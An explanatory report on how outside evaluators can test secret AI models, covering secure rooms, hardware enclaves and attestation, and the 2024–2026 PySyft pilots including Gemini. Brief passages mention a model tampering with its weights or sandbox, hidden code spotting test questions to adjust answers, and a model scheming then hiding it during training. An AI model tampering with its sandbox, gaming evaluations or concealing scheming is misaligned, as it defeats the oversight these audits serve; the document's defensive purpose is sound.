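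Statistical agencies' procedures are also too slow for testing a model before its release. Outside evaluators often get only days, so a six-week output review would last much longer than the test. Waiting matters less to an economist whose project can run for up to five years. An AI host could avoid most of the delay by accrediting people and agreeing on types of test before a model is ready, leaving only the output checks to be done during the test.

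### Source-code rooms in patent cases

Patent lawsuits offer a precedent in which both sides have commercial secrets. A company that claims a rival's software uses its invention needs experts to read the rival's source code, and the rival doesn't want those experts to take copies away. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model protective order for such cases.

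Under the model order, the rival puts its code on a computer that is kept in a secured room and not connected to the internet or other machines. The experts can read and search the code but may not copy it to any device. They can request paper copies of limited portions needed for court filings or expert reports, but not just to read the code outside the room. The side inspecting the code keeps a record of everyone who has seen it. Individual orders often also limit how many pages, or how many consecutive pages, the experts can print.

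The order also gives the experts some protection. The code's owner may watch them during the review, but only to make sure that they don't record or copy anything. A similar rule would help AI evaluators, who need a host to check their conduct without learning their methods. Many orders also bar people who have seen the code from helping to draft related patents for a period, often two years. Similarly, a developer could ask evaluators to promise not to work on a competing model.

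The strongest objection to copying these rooms is that the experts who use them only have to read. Source code is written for people to understand, so an expert can learn a lot from it on one offline computer and prove a point with a few printed pages. Nobody can learn much by reading a trillion weights, so evaluators have to run the model, often thousands of times, and their evidence may consist of large sets of activations. They would need an offline cluster, and a page limit would be meaningless for much of what they produce.

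In patent cases, a judge can also order a company to let experts inspect its code, and can punish anyone who breaks the rules. But most outside access to AI models depends on the developer's consent. Casper and colleagues want someone to adjudicate when a developer objects to a request, as courts already do for source code. Adjudication of this kind would be worth adopting for AI models even if secure rooms are not.

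### Rooms built for classified material

Governments use stricter rooms for intelligence work, known in the United States as sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish proposed using SCIFs for AI audits on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Auditors would hand over their phones and other belongings at the door of a room shielded against sound and radio signals. Armed guards would protect the room, and staff would regularly search it for hidden devices. Inside, the auditors could have full access to the model.

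Volkov and colleagues also suggest a less strict version that uses locked-down laptops. These would have no USB ports, printing or external displays, and would do little except identify the user and connect to the developer's research system. Software could monitor for unusual activity and lock a laptop remotely. Like the Census Bureau's thin clients, the laptops would limit the researcher to a screen and a keyboard.

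They expect the rooms to be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, and suggest sharing existing ones. But they leave the cost analysis to later work, and they don't know whether a SCIF would reduce an auditor's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. With a tenfold reduction, an auditor would need two working weeks in the room to do about one day's ordinary work.

A more basic objection is that the leaks Volkov and colleagues cite don't show a need for guards and shielding. They cite LLaMA and a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. Mistral had reportedly shared its model with a few other companies, and an employee at one of them leaked it in January 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to outsiders. An ordinary remote desktop, with the weights on the developer's own servers, would have avoided handing out copies and cost much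 less than guards and shielding.

Guards and shielding make more sense against a spy who smuggles in a recording device. But Volkov and colleagues recognise that the rooms would need either enough computing hardware to run frontier models or a link to it. A terabyte of weights requires many specialised chips, so a room at a university would probably connect to a data centre elsewhere, which the room's guards would not protect.

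## How a hardware enclave accepts weights and proves what it will do with them

Most hardware enclaves used to protect AI models from a host are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and cloud companies run many of them on one server under a control program called a hypervisor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that keep the hypervisor and the rest of the host's software out of a virtual machine's memory.

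### From the factory to the key

The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip. As Trask and colleagues explain, the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate random key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk.

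The next step is measurement. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same one. Each layer of software is hashed before it runs, starting with the firmware and continuing through the operating system to the application. The chip keeps a running total. If L is the next layer, H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end, the new total is

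m_new = H(m_old ‖ H(L)).

Changing one byte of any layer, or loading two layers in a different order, changes the final total. *Kettle* (2026) describes a tool that builds software inside enclaves and also includes the operating system's start-up options in the total. Otherwise, the host could change those options without anyone noticing.

The measured layers, the chip and the chip's firmware make up the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in any part of it can expose the weights, so builders remove components they don't need. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, for example, specifies a virtual machine with no remote login and no administrator's command line.

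To check an enclave, the developer sends it a fresh random number (a nonce). The chip returns a signed report (the attestation) that contains the final hash, the nonce and a public key the enclave created when it started. The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The public key lets the developer encrypt a message that only this enclave can open. Without that key in the report, a dishonest host could forward a real enclave's report and then collect the secrets itself.

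The developer can encrypt the weights long before the exchange and leave them in ordinary cloud storage. The exchange then only has to deliver the decryption key, which is typically 32 bytes long and held by a program called a key server. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a verifier first compares the evidence with a list of approved values. It rejects old reports, unexpected firmware and machines with security features turned off. If everything matches, the key server sends the key, and the enclave decrypts the weights inside protected memory and runs the model. At shutdown the chip destroys the key that encrypts its memory, which makes anything left there unreadable.

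### Joining the processor to a GPU

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the main processor (CPU), but large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have to decrypt the weights before computing with them. NVIDIA's H100 was in the first generation of commercial GPUs that could join an enclave, but it can't form one without a confidential virtual machine on the CPU.

NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from patents, the public parts of NVIDIA's software and experiments on an H100. The CPU enclave and the GPU first agree on a shared secret, from which they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. The CPU enclave encrypts a block of weights and puts it in a staging area in ordinary memory, where the host can access it but can't decrypt it. The GPU fetches the block, checks that nobody has altered it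 and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory.

A firewall blocks the host from that region and from most of the GPU's control settings. Gu and colleagues scanned these settings as a hostile host would. They found that 7.94% of the addresses returned a nonzero value with protection off, compared with 0.02% with it on. With protection on, 1,042 fields were still readable, and the researchers asked NVIDIA what they were for.

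The GPU has a built-in identity key and signs its own report, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. Intel advises checking the CPU and GPU together, because the CPU enclave establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data sent to it. A GPU report alone could come from a genuine H100 attached to a virtual machine that leaks everything. Only the CPU's measurement covers the program that runs the model.

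*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100's memory is not encrypted, so protecting data there depends on preventing access to it. NVLink, the fast link between H100s, is not encrypted either. This matters for large models because a terabyte of weights would fill at least thirteen 80-gigabyte H100s. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs do encrypt the link, and one confidential virtual machine can use up to eight of them, according to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

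### Why the hash has to be reproducible

A hash can show that the software hasn't changed, but not what it does. To find that out, somebody has to read the source code and confirm that the program in the enclave was compiled from it. A reproducible build makes the second step possible, because the same source always compiles to the same bytes. Anyone can then compile the published source, calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the report. Trask and colleagues point out that a single person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

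Ordinary compilers often prevent a program from being reproduced exactly by writing the date or a folder name into it. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments and could not reproduce 91% of them. Eighty-eight could not be checked because they did not provide both source code and a reference version to compare with. Of the other 27, the team reproduced ten, but needed private information from the developers for three. The team also interviewed 12 enclave developers, ten of whom said they neither prioritised reproducibility nor considered it during development.

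The sample came from cloud marketplaces and a public list of open-source projects, so it is weak evidence of what a careful developer and evaluator could build for themselves. But it gives them reason to check whether enclave software is reproducible rather than assume it is.

Some layers will stay closed because Intel and AMD don't publish the lowest-level firmware in their processors, so users have to trust the two companies for it. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that every customer gets the same firmware, because a host then can't load a special version for one victim.

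Software that is a trade secret is harder to verify because outsiders can't see the source code to rebuild the program. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes inspecting the source inside enclaves too. One enclave compiles the secret source and signs a statement linking the source's hash to the finished program's hash. Another runs public checking tools on the same source and signs the findings. An outsider can match the hashes and conclude that the running program came from the source that produced those findings.

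Imamura demonstrated the checking step with Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security flaws. But a developer could run many checks and show only the favorable results, so Imamura wants the outsider to specify the checks. A clean scan is also much weaker evidence than a careful reading of the code, especially when someone may have hidden a leak on purpose.

### One model and one secret test

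Suppose a developer has a terabyte of secret weights and an evaluator has 500 secret questions with an answer key. They rent a confidential virtual machine with GPUs from a cloud company that neither of them trusts.

1. They agree on a public program that puts every question to the model, marks the answers and outputs only the percentage correct. Each of them builds it from source and gets the same hash.
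2. The developer encrypts the weights and the evaluator encrypts the questions, each with a different key. Both upload the encrypted files.
3. The cloud company starts the enclave, which creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
4. The developer and the evaluator each send a nonce and receive signed reports on the CPU and GPU. Each checks them without relying on the other's verdict.
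5. Each encrypts the key to their own file with the enclave's public key and sends it.
6. The enclave decrypts both files, runs the test and releases the score. With it comes a signed statement of the hashes of the program, the weights and the questions.
7. The enclave shuts down, and the chip destroys the memory key.

If the cloud company starts an altered program, the hash is wrong and neither side sends a key. If it replays an old report, the nonce is wrong, and if it inserts its own public key, the signature check fails. The company can still shut the enclave down, because enclaves don't guarantee that the work will finish.

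The weak point in this example is the public program. Code that runs a frontier model reveals the model's architecture, so the developer may refuse to show it. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only approved functions from public libraries such as PyTorch, none of which can send data out. For example, hidden code can multiply two matrices but can't open a network connection. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code can't leak the questions, without knowing exactly what it computes. Google's proprietary code kept the Gemini pilot from fully achieving this compromise.

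The developer could still supply a tamer model than the one it sells. The hash of the weights would reveal this only if the evaluator could compare it with the hash of the model that the public uses.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, published in June 2025, partly to make that comparison possible. In an optional first stage, an enclave compresses the model and signs a statement that the smaller version came from the original. For the audit, the developer sends encrypted weights and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The auditor's code runs in a sandbox so that it can't interfere with the rest of the enclave. The signed result then goes into a public log.

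In the last stage, members of the public use the model inside another enclave, which starts only if the hash of the weights matches the log. The user receives a signed record with each answer, linking the model, the question, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a dangerous answer could take this record to a regulator as proof that the audit missed something.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small public model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model to four bits per weight to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarising news articles) and ToxicChat (attempts to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on ordinary CPUs and an uncompressed one on a GPU.

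| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave barely affected the answers. The differences between the three CPU accuracies are small enough to be due to chance with 500 questions. In the enclave, the model gave toxic replies to 2.4% of the ToxicChat prompts, compared with 2.6% on the GPU.

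Inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on the GPU ($5.80 versus $0.12) and, according to the paper's summary, 2.2 times as much as on a CPU. The summary puts the enclave at 21.7 times the cost of the GPU, but that figure matches the ratio between a CPU without an enclave and the GPU. At these speeds, generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU.

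Most of that gap comes from using CPUs. The enclave itself slowed the model by about a tenth, and the cost doubled mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. The prototype is therefore poor evidence about the price of confidential computing on GPUs. It shows that the audit stage can produce sensible results, although the model and the tests were public, so no real secrets were at stake.

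To prove in the last stage that the public gets the audited model, a developer would have to serve its product from enclaves, a much larger commitment than running one test.

### Anthropic's design for guarding weights

A developer might want to serve its product that way anyway, because it would protect the weights from thieves and cloud staff. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), sets out how to design such a service.

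The program in the enclave should be a generic "loader", which decrypts a model, runs it and returns the output. It must not contain the developer's secrets, because the program file is normally not encrypted and anyone on the host could reverse-engineer it. The model's architecture should arrive encrypted along with the weights. One loader can then serve many models and will rarely need to change, which also makes it easier to review.

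Much of the paper is about where to put the key server. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but the cloud company, or an intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account, could rewrite the rules and decrypt the weights. Running the server on the developer's own machine avoids this, but the developer then has to build it securely and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are difficult. If the key server runs inside the enclave, the key never leaves it. However, some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key whenever they stopped.

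For an outside evaluation lasting a few weeks, the developer's own machine seems the best choice. The developer could approve each release of the key and keep the server offline the rest of the time, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for particularly risky models.

They also warn that malicious code inserted on the computer that compiles the loader would end up next to the decrypted weights. No single party should control this step, so the other parties should rebuild the program themselves, use analysis tools to compare the compiled file with the source, or use a version that a third party has built and vetted.

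Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the company's early work on such a system. Some AI chips don't fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic puts the loader in a separate virtual machine and relies on its cloud providers for physical security. The loader accepts only programs signed by an Anthropic build server, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code. The rest of the software stays outside, where engineers can change it without endangering the weights. Anthropic may later limit how much data can leave the machines that hold decrypted weights.

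The design would need substantial changes for outside research. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals from its scope, and they say the loader should do nothing with the weights beyond what running the model requires. Such a loader would not record activations or calculate gradients. If evaluators also had to submit their programs to Anthropic for review and signature, the developer would see their methods.

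### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report doesn't rule out a leak, since a program written to send the weights out passes every check once somebody has approved it. Accidental flaws are harder to spot than deliberate ones. If the code that reads the evaluator's file of questions has a bug, a specially made file might run commands inside the enclave, where the weights are decrypted.

The hash would not change if that happened, because the chip calculated it when the enclave started. Some systems also take measurements later. Imamura describes a Linux feature that hashes files as the system uses them and adds the results to a protected log. This can reveal that someone has run a new program, but it may not reveal an attacker who takes over a program already in memory, because that attacker may never open a new file.

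Trask and colleagues suggest that enclaves could help test very capable models, because a model that tampered with its weights or sandbox would change the hash and the machine would halt immediately. A measurement taken only at start-up can't detect later tampering, so the enclave would need to check the weights and sandbox continuously and have a way to stop the machine when a check failed.

A loader with a serious flaw can remain a threat even after reviewers replace it. The old version still produces a genuine report with a hash that the key server once accepted. Unless someone removes that hash from the approved list, an attacker can start the old loader, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". They also warn against releasing keys to an enclave in debug mode, which lets the host watch what the software does.

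Attestation also depends on protecting the chip's secrets, and attackers have sometimes extracted them. Even if the chip is secure, the attestation report covers only one enclave, not the developer's other copies of the weights, such as an insecure backup.

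## Pilots from 2024 to 2026: what was run and what was left out

OpenMined has developed PySyft, an open-source program that lets people run approved code on files they cannot see, since 2017. Four tests of outside access to AI systems have used it. UK AISI and Anthropic took part in a rehearsal in 2024. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and studies open models, tried the same workflow on training data. In 2026, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) each used PySyft to query one of Google DeepMind's Gemini models.

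| Pilot | Owner's secret | Evaluator's secret | Who ran the machines | What the evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Anthropic, 2024 | None: a public model | None: public data | Microsoft ran the enclave; each organisation stored its own file | Run approved code and collect the model's outputs |
| EleutherAI | Partly real: a mix of public and non-public text | None: EleutherAI read the code | EleutherAI | Search the data and see a summary |
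| AVERI, 2026 | Real: Gemini's weights and code | Real: unused test prompts | Google | Send prompts and read replies |
| Singapore AISI, 2026 | Real: Gemini's weights and code | Real: its own private prompts | Google | Send prompts and read replies |

### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

Trask and colleagues tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation that involved secrets from both. They used files that would do no harm if the software failed. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI published in 2019, instead of one of its own models. UK AISI supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of its confidential tests.

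Anthropic and UK AISI each set up a small cluster of ordinary computers to hold their file and a mock version of it. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, using an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked its attestation reports. The organisations had to change their firewall rules so the machines could communicate.

A researcher studied the mock files and wrote the test in Python, then submitted it with rules on how the enclave could use the real files. People at both organisations read the code and signed it. The enclave fetched the files over an encrypted link, ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

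Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the code and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, about 4%.

Trask and colleagues want future research to find ways around the half-hour of human work. That seems a minor problem, even for evaluators who have only a few days with a model, because people approve a program once and it can then send the model five questions or five thousand. But the reviewers in this pilot had an easy job because the model's code was public and they could read all of it. Secret code with parts blacked out would take longer to review.

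The team also wanted to assess how long each organisation took to get permission to take part. That figure would be more useful to a future evaluator than the 28 minutes, but the published account doesn't include it.

Participants complained that the process showed them too much technical detail. They wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without displaying the certificates behind it.

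The pilot could not show whether the enclave would protect a valuable secret, since nobody had a reason to attack it. It also provides little evidence about larger systems. Trask and colleagues cite earlier work for their estimate that a GPU enclave reduces speed by less than 5%. They warn that in a cluster of enclaves, the timing of messages between GPUs might leak information about the model, a risk they could not study with one GPU.

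The pilot only collected the model's outputs, but the researcher's code ran alongside the model, so the same process could in principle have handled an experiment on activations.

### Searching a private training dataset

EleutherAI and OpenMined used the workflow to look for dangerous biological knowledge in a language model's training data. EleutherAI hosted over 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary text from public collections, but UK AISI had supplied a non-public set with many mentions of *Bacillus subtilis* (a soil bacterium), influenza and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These three were chosen as fairly harmless substitutes for more dangerous biological agents.

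The evaluator wrote a keyword search and tried it on mock data. The search used TF-IDF, a standard formula that gives a document a high score if a term appears often in it and in few other documents. EleutherAI reviewed the code before it ran on the real data. The search flagged about 60 documents, which EleutherAI inspected before releasing a summary.

| Search term | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
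|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The search probably worked best for *subtilis* because people write that name in fewer ways than the other two. The team could calculate these figures only because it already knew which documents were relevant. A real evaluator would not know this, and might not realise from a summary alone that the influenza search had missed 43% of the relevant documents. EleutherAI therefore advises evaluators to measure a method's accuracy before using it remotely. It also suggests that a developer could release a small sample of the documents so that the evaluator can see what went wrong.

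This project protected only the owner of the data. EleutherAI saw the evaluator's code, so the evaluator could not have kept a search term secret from it. Its account describes no enclave, and the evaluator had to trust EleutherAI to run the code unchanged and on the promised data. EleutherAI recognises this problem and wants later versions to provide much better assurance.

That assurance would matter a great deal if outsiders began to inspect developers' training data. Apollo Research called for such inspections in July 2026, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Apollo thinks a model might start scheming partway through training and learn to hide it before training ends, so it wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, training datasets and records of the model's attempts at training tasks. A developer could run an approved search on a cleaned-up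 copy of the data. To make that harder, developers could publish a hash of each dataset when training begins, so an enclave could later confirm it was searching the same files.

### Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the unused questions

The 2026 pilots were the first in the series with real secrets on both sides. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced them for Google DeepMind on 27 August and described the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, as "frontier class". That is generous, since Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in its family and Google had made it generally available in July 2025, more than a year before the announcement. However, its weights were secret, unlike those of GPT-2.

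AVERI went first and Singapore AISI second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's prompts came from MLCommons, an industry group that produces AI benchmarks, including AILuminate, which tests whether a model gives harmful replies. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test.

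The pilot used reserve prompts that nobody had given to a model. They covered subjects such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore AISI wrote or obtained its own private set of prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

Trask and colleagues mention that MLCommons's medical platform had already evaluated encrypted imaging models in Confidential Space, the Google Cloud service that the Gemini pilots used.

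The Gemini enclave was a single virtual machine with Intel's TDX and one H100 GPU. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on that GPU, so the pilots did not require protecting weights as they moved between GPUs. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as the next step.

In its pilot, AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted Gemini's replies and had its own staff judge them. MLCommons normally uses a group of specially tuned models to judge replies. Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies in either pilot, according to OpenMined.

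According to MINT Research, AVERI then gave Google a confidential report that was mostly qualitative, with a few figures. The partners published no scores, and Trask and colleagues don't give the number of prompts. The pilots therefore give readers evidence about the method but none about whether Gemini is safe. Even a confidential report can give away the questions if it describes in detail what made the model fail.

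The lack of scores does not seem to reflect a financial interest. Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, said it took no payment for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### How far the evaluators had to trust Google

Google developed the model and hosted it on its own machines, so most of the risk fell on AVERI and Singapore AISI, which sent secret test prompts to those machines.

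Rewriting Gemini's software so that its hidden parts called only approved open-source functions was too much work for the project. The code that would handle those prompts therefore still included proprietary parts that nobody outside Google could inspect or check against the approved list. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it.

Google's model server exchanged data with the other software through Unix domain sockets, which connect programs on the same machine without using a network. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't rule out a leak, because a program that uses these sockets can also open a network connection unless something else prevents it.

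AVERI could not reproduce the build of the enclave's operating system to confirm that it came from the source code Google publishes, because each build uses private signing keys. Google also publishes the hashes that users should expect, and outsiders have validated the build process.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so the evaluators relied partly on Google to confirm that its own machine was running the right software.

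These gaps mean that Google could probably have read the prompts if it had been determined to, though nothing suggests that it tried. The pilots offered much better protection against accidents. An enclave that keeps the prompts encrypted and deletes them at the end makes them far less likely to enter a training set by mistake, even if nobody has read every line of the enclave's code.

For a commercial benchmark, that is a real improvement on a promise not to keep logs. Isaac and colleagues also hope to use the method for cybersecurity tests and for sensitive tests by government bodies. A government with classified questions would have good reason to insist on closing the gaps first, especially if the developer were foreign.

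Trask and colleagues don't describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. AVERI could have got some assurance by sending a few harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and comparing the replies. Small differences would not prove that the weights differed, because the hardware may have differed too. The enclave used an NVIDIA GPU, while Google trained the model on its own TPU chips, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card*, and may also serve customers from them. A large difference would still be worth investigating.

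### Secret questions without deeper access

AVERI and Singapore AISI had only black-box access to Gemini. Trask and colleagues present their method as a way for evaluators to work with model weights without receiving a copy. The pilots don't yet support that claim, because none of them included an experiment that needed the weights.

Such experiments would probably be harder with Gemini than with GPT-2. Google's software would have to record the activations for the evaluator, and AVERI could not inspect some of that software. Google would also have to decide which activations the evaluator could take away. This question didn't arise in the pilots because Google already lets customers keep Gemini's replies.

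The Gemini pilots also add little to what the 2024 pilot found about speed and cost. Trask and colleagues again put the loss of speed at under 5%, but they take the figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it themselves. They identify legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck but don't report how long either took. The only timing from any of these pilots is therefore still the 28 minutes from 2024, which covers a public model and five rows of data.

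Better figures on the work these tests take will soon be useful beyond the few who volunteer for them. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law, supported by AVERI, that will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from 2028. According to MINT Research, Carly Tryens, who wrote AVERI's account of the pilot, argues that such rules require audits to be secure and private but include little guidance on how to achieve this. A regulator who wanted to require double-blind tests would need to know how many weeks of legal and engineering work each one takes.

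### Related work since August 2026

Companies have continued to develop the underlying tools, and in September 2026 OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for tying model weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. The demonstration therefore tested less of the hardware than the GPT-2 pilot, which ran in a working enclave.

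According to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026), OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, which uses hardware enclaves to hide customers' prompts from the company that runs the model. Private inference gives outsiders no new access to weights. But if developers offered it widely, evaluators could keep their questions secret while using a model as ordinary customers, without negotiating a pilot for each test.

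Miller also describes an experiment by the security researcher HD Moore, who put fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of those providers. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. This doesn't establish that an enclave failed, and three companies are a very small sample. Evaluators could still use the technique by adding a few made-up facts to a secret test and later checking whether the developer's newer models had memorised them.

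## Working inside an enclave, and whether researchers find it usable

AVERI could plan its test of Gemini in advance because other people had already written the prompts. Research on a model's internals is harder to plan, because a researcher decides what to try next only after seeing the result of the last experiment. How well an enclave suits this work depends mostly on whether somebody has to approve every step.

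### Submitting code for approval

In the design that OpenMined piloted in 2024, an outside researcher first writes code against a mock model. This is enough to catch a misspelt function name or a list of the wrong length, but it can't show whether the experiment is any good. For example, a researcher looking for the part of a secret model that recognises tests can't learn from the mock whether their method works, because its invented activations contain no trace of test awareness. A small open model would be better for trying out the experiment, though it might not recognise tests either.

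Once the code runs on the mock, the researcher submits it to both organisations, as in the GPT-2 rehearsal, and waits for their approval. Trask and colleagues also gave them a shared log of everything that happened in the project. One rule in OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* lets approved code run only once, so a researcher who finds a mistake in the result has to correct the code and ask for approval again.

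The reviewers have to check submitted code carefully. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), PySyft up to version 0.9.5 neither checked the code for dangerous operations nor isolated it properly while it ran, so human review was the main safeguard.

OpenMined had already used PySyft with LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion in a project that ended in November 2023. *OpenMined*, a case study on the British government's website, describes how four outside researchers queried logs of how people used the platforms' recommendation systems. The first researcher collected basic statistics for the others to build their projects on.

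OpenMined prefers this process to on-site visits, which restrict who can carry out an audit, where and when. It also prefers the process to an interface that the company designs alone, because the company could leave out whatever it didn't want outsiders to test. It lists as another benefit that the owner can review code at its own pace, although this means the researcher has to wait.

On those two platforms, software could provide some of the protection. PySyft enforced differential privacy, which limits what results can reveal about any one person. Model weights are not records about separate people, so this method does little to protect them. In *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, the designer who led OpenMined's earlier PyGrid platform also found differential privacy a poor fit for AI evaluations, where several organisations contribute different datasets and models. So for now,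 people have to read the code themselves.

### Hiding code behind a list of approved operations

Reading the code is harder when some of it is secret. For blacked-out code, Trask and colleagues use a list of approved functions. This rests on the idea that any program consists of smaller functions, which consist of smaller ones still, until the pieces are too elementary to be secret. For example, everyone knows how to multiply two matrices, so a developer's secret is the order in which it multiplies them.

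A developer's program might read a prompt, pass it through the model's layers and return some text. The developer shows the first and last steps and hides the middle one. A tool called syft-restrict checks every call in the hidden step against the list, and the enclave attests to the result.

The list protects against leaks but not against cheating. Hidden code that only does arithmetic could still detect a likely test question and adjust the answer. Attestation would not reveal this, because the evaluator approved the program without seeing the hidden code.

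The method also works less well for an evaluator's hidden code, which runs beside the weights and produces results that leave the enclave. Copying and rearranging numbers are elementary operations, but a program that uses only those could output the weights in place of a score. Trask and colleagues say the evaluator's list must also exclude methods that leak the developer's secrets. But whether an operation leaks anything depends on which numbers it handles and where the result goes, so limiting the output would probably protect the developer better than banning more functions. The developer's hidden code could similarly put test questions into the results if both sides received them. Sending the results only to the evaluator prevents this.

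Other developers may well share the practical problem Google had in the Gemini pilots, where replacing its own functions with public ones was too much work, because a company that runs models for millions of customers has good reason to write its own faster code.

*In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, an older academic paper, proposes having the enclave check a secret program against the data owner's privacy policy without showing the owner the code. The developer would not have to rewrite its software around public libraries, but someone would still have to write a policy that covered every way a prompt could leak.

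### Working interactively

On a remote desktop, the researcher works directly on a machine connected to the model. Reviewers check only the output that leaves the enclave, not each program before it runs, so the London researcher could run one experiment at 9:00 and another at 9:15.

The host has to trust the researcher more, and for longer. An account that stays open for a month gives an intruder far more to exploit than a program that runs once and stops. Hurel and colleagues list stolen logins and access that outlasts the evaluation among their categories of security risk.

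Researchers also lose tools on a locked-down desktop. For example, the PyPI page for *nnsight*, a Python research library, now includes instructions for the AI coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Researchers who rely on such agents would be unable to use them without an internet connection, unless the host installed a model inside the environment.

A third possibility is a remote interface to the model's internals, such as the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. NDIF's *The Fabric* offers researchers free remote access to large open models. They write their experiments on their own computers, using NNsight.

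*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The researcher enters the words "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, so that it writes, for example, "lie" instead of "truth". The change takes three lines of code.

The model runs on NDIF, not on the researcher's computer. NNsight turns the three lines into a graph, a list of linked operations such as reading a value, changing it and passing it on. It sends the graph to NDIF, which inserts the operations into the model's calculation and returns only the values marked for saving. NDIF keeps its models loaded, and in the team's tests this made it faster than a researcher's own high-performance machine for models of three billion parameters or more.

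In the 2024 design, NNsight builds the graph from 217 basic operations. Because this set of operations is limited, NDIF can safely run many people's experiments on one copy of a model. Garçon, an internal Anthropic system, accepts arbitrary code, so each user needs a separate copy of the model.

An organization hosting secret weights could adapt this idea by reviewing the vocabulary once instead of every program. The researcher could then run any experiment that uses only that vocabulary and get an answer immediately. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer such access to closed models, but NDIF did not provide it.

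The developer would have to change at least two things about NNsight to use it with a secret model. NNsight lets users work with a copy of the model's parameters, so the interface would have to refuse to save weights and limit how many activations it returned. NNsight also downloads an outline of the model, without the weights, to the researcher's computer so that code can refer to particular layers. This outline reveals much of the architecture. Trask and colleagues suggested in 2024 using NNsight to hide the architecture, but this would work only if the developer replaced the outline with something vaguer, such as numbered points where researchers may read or change values.

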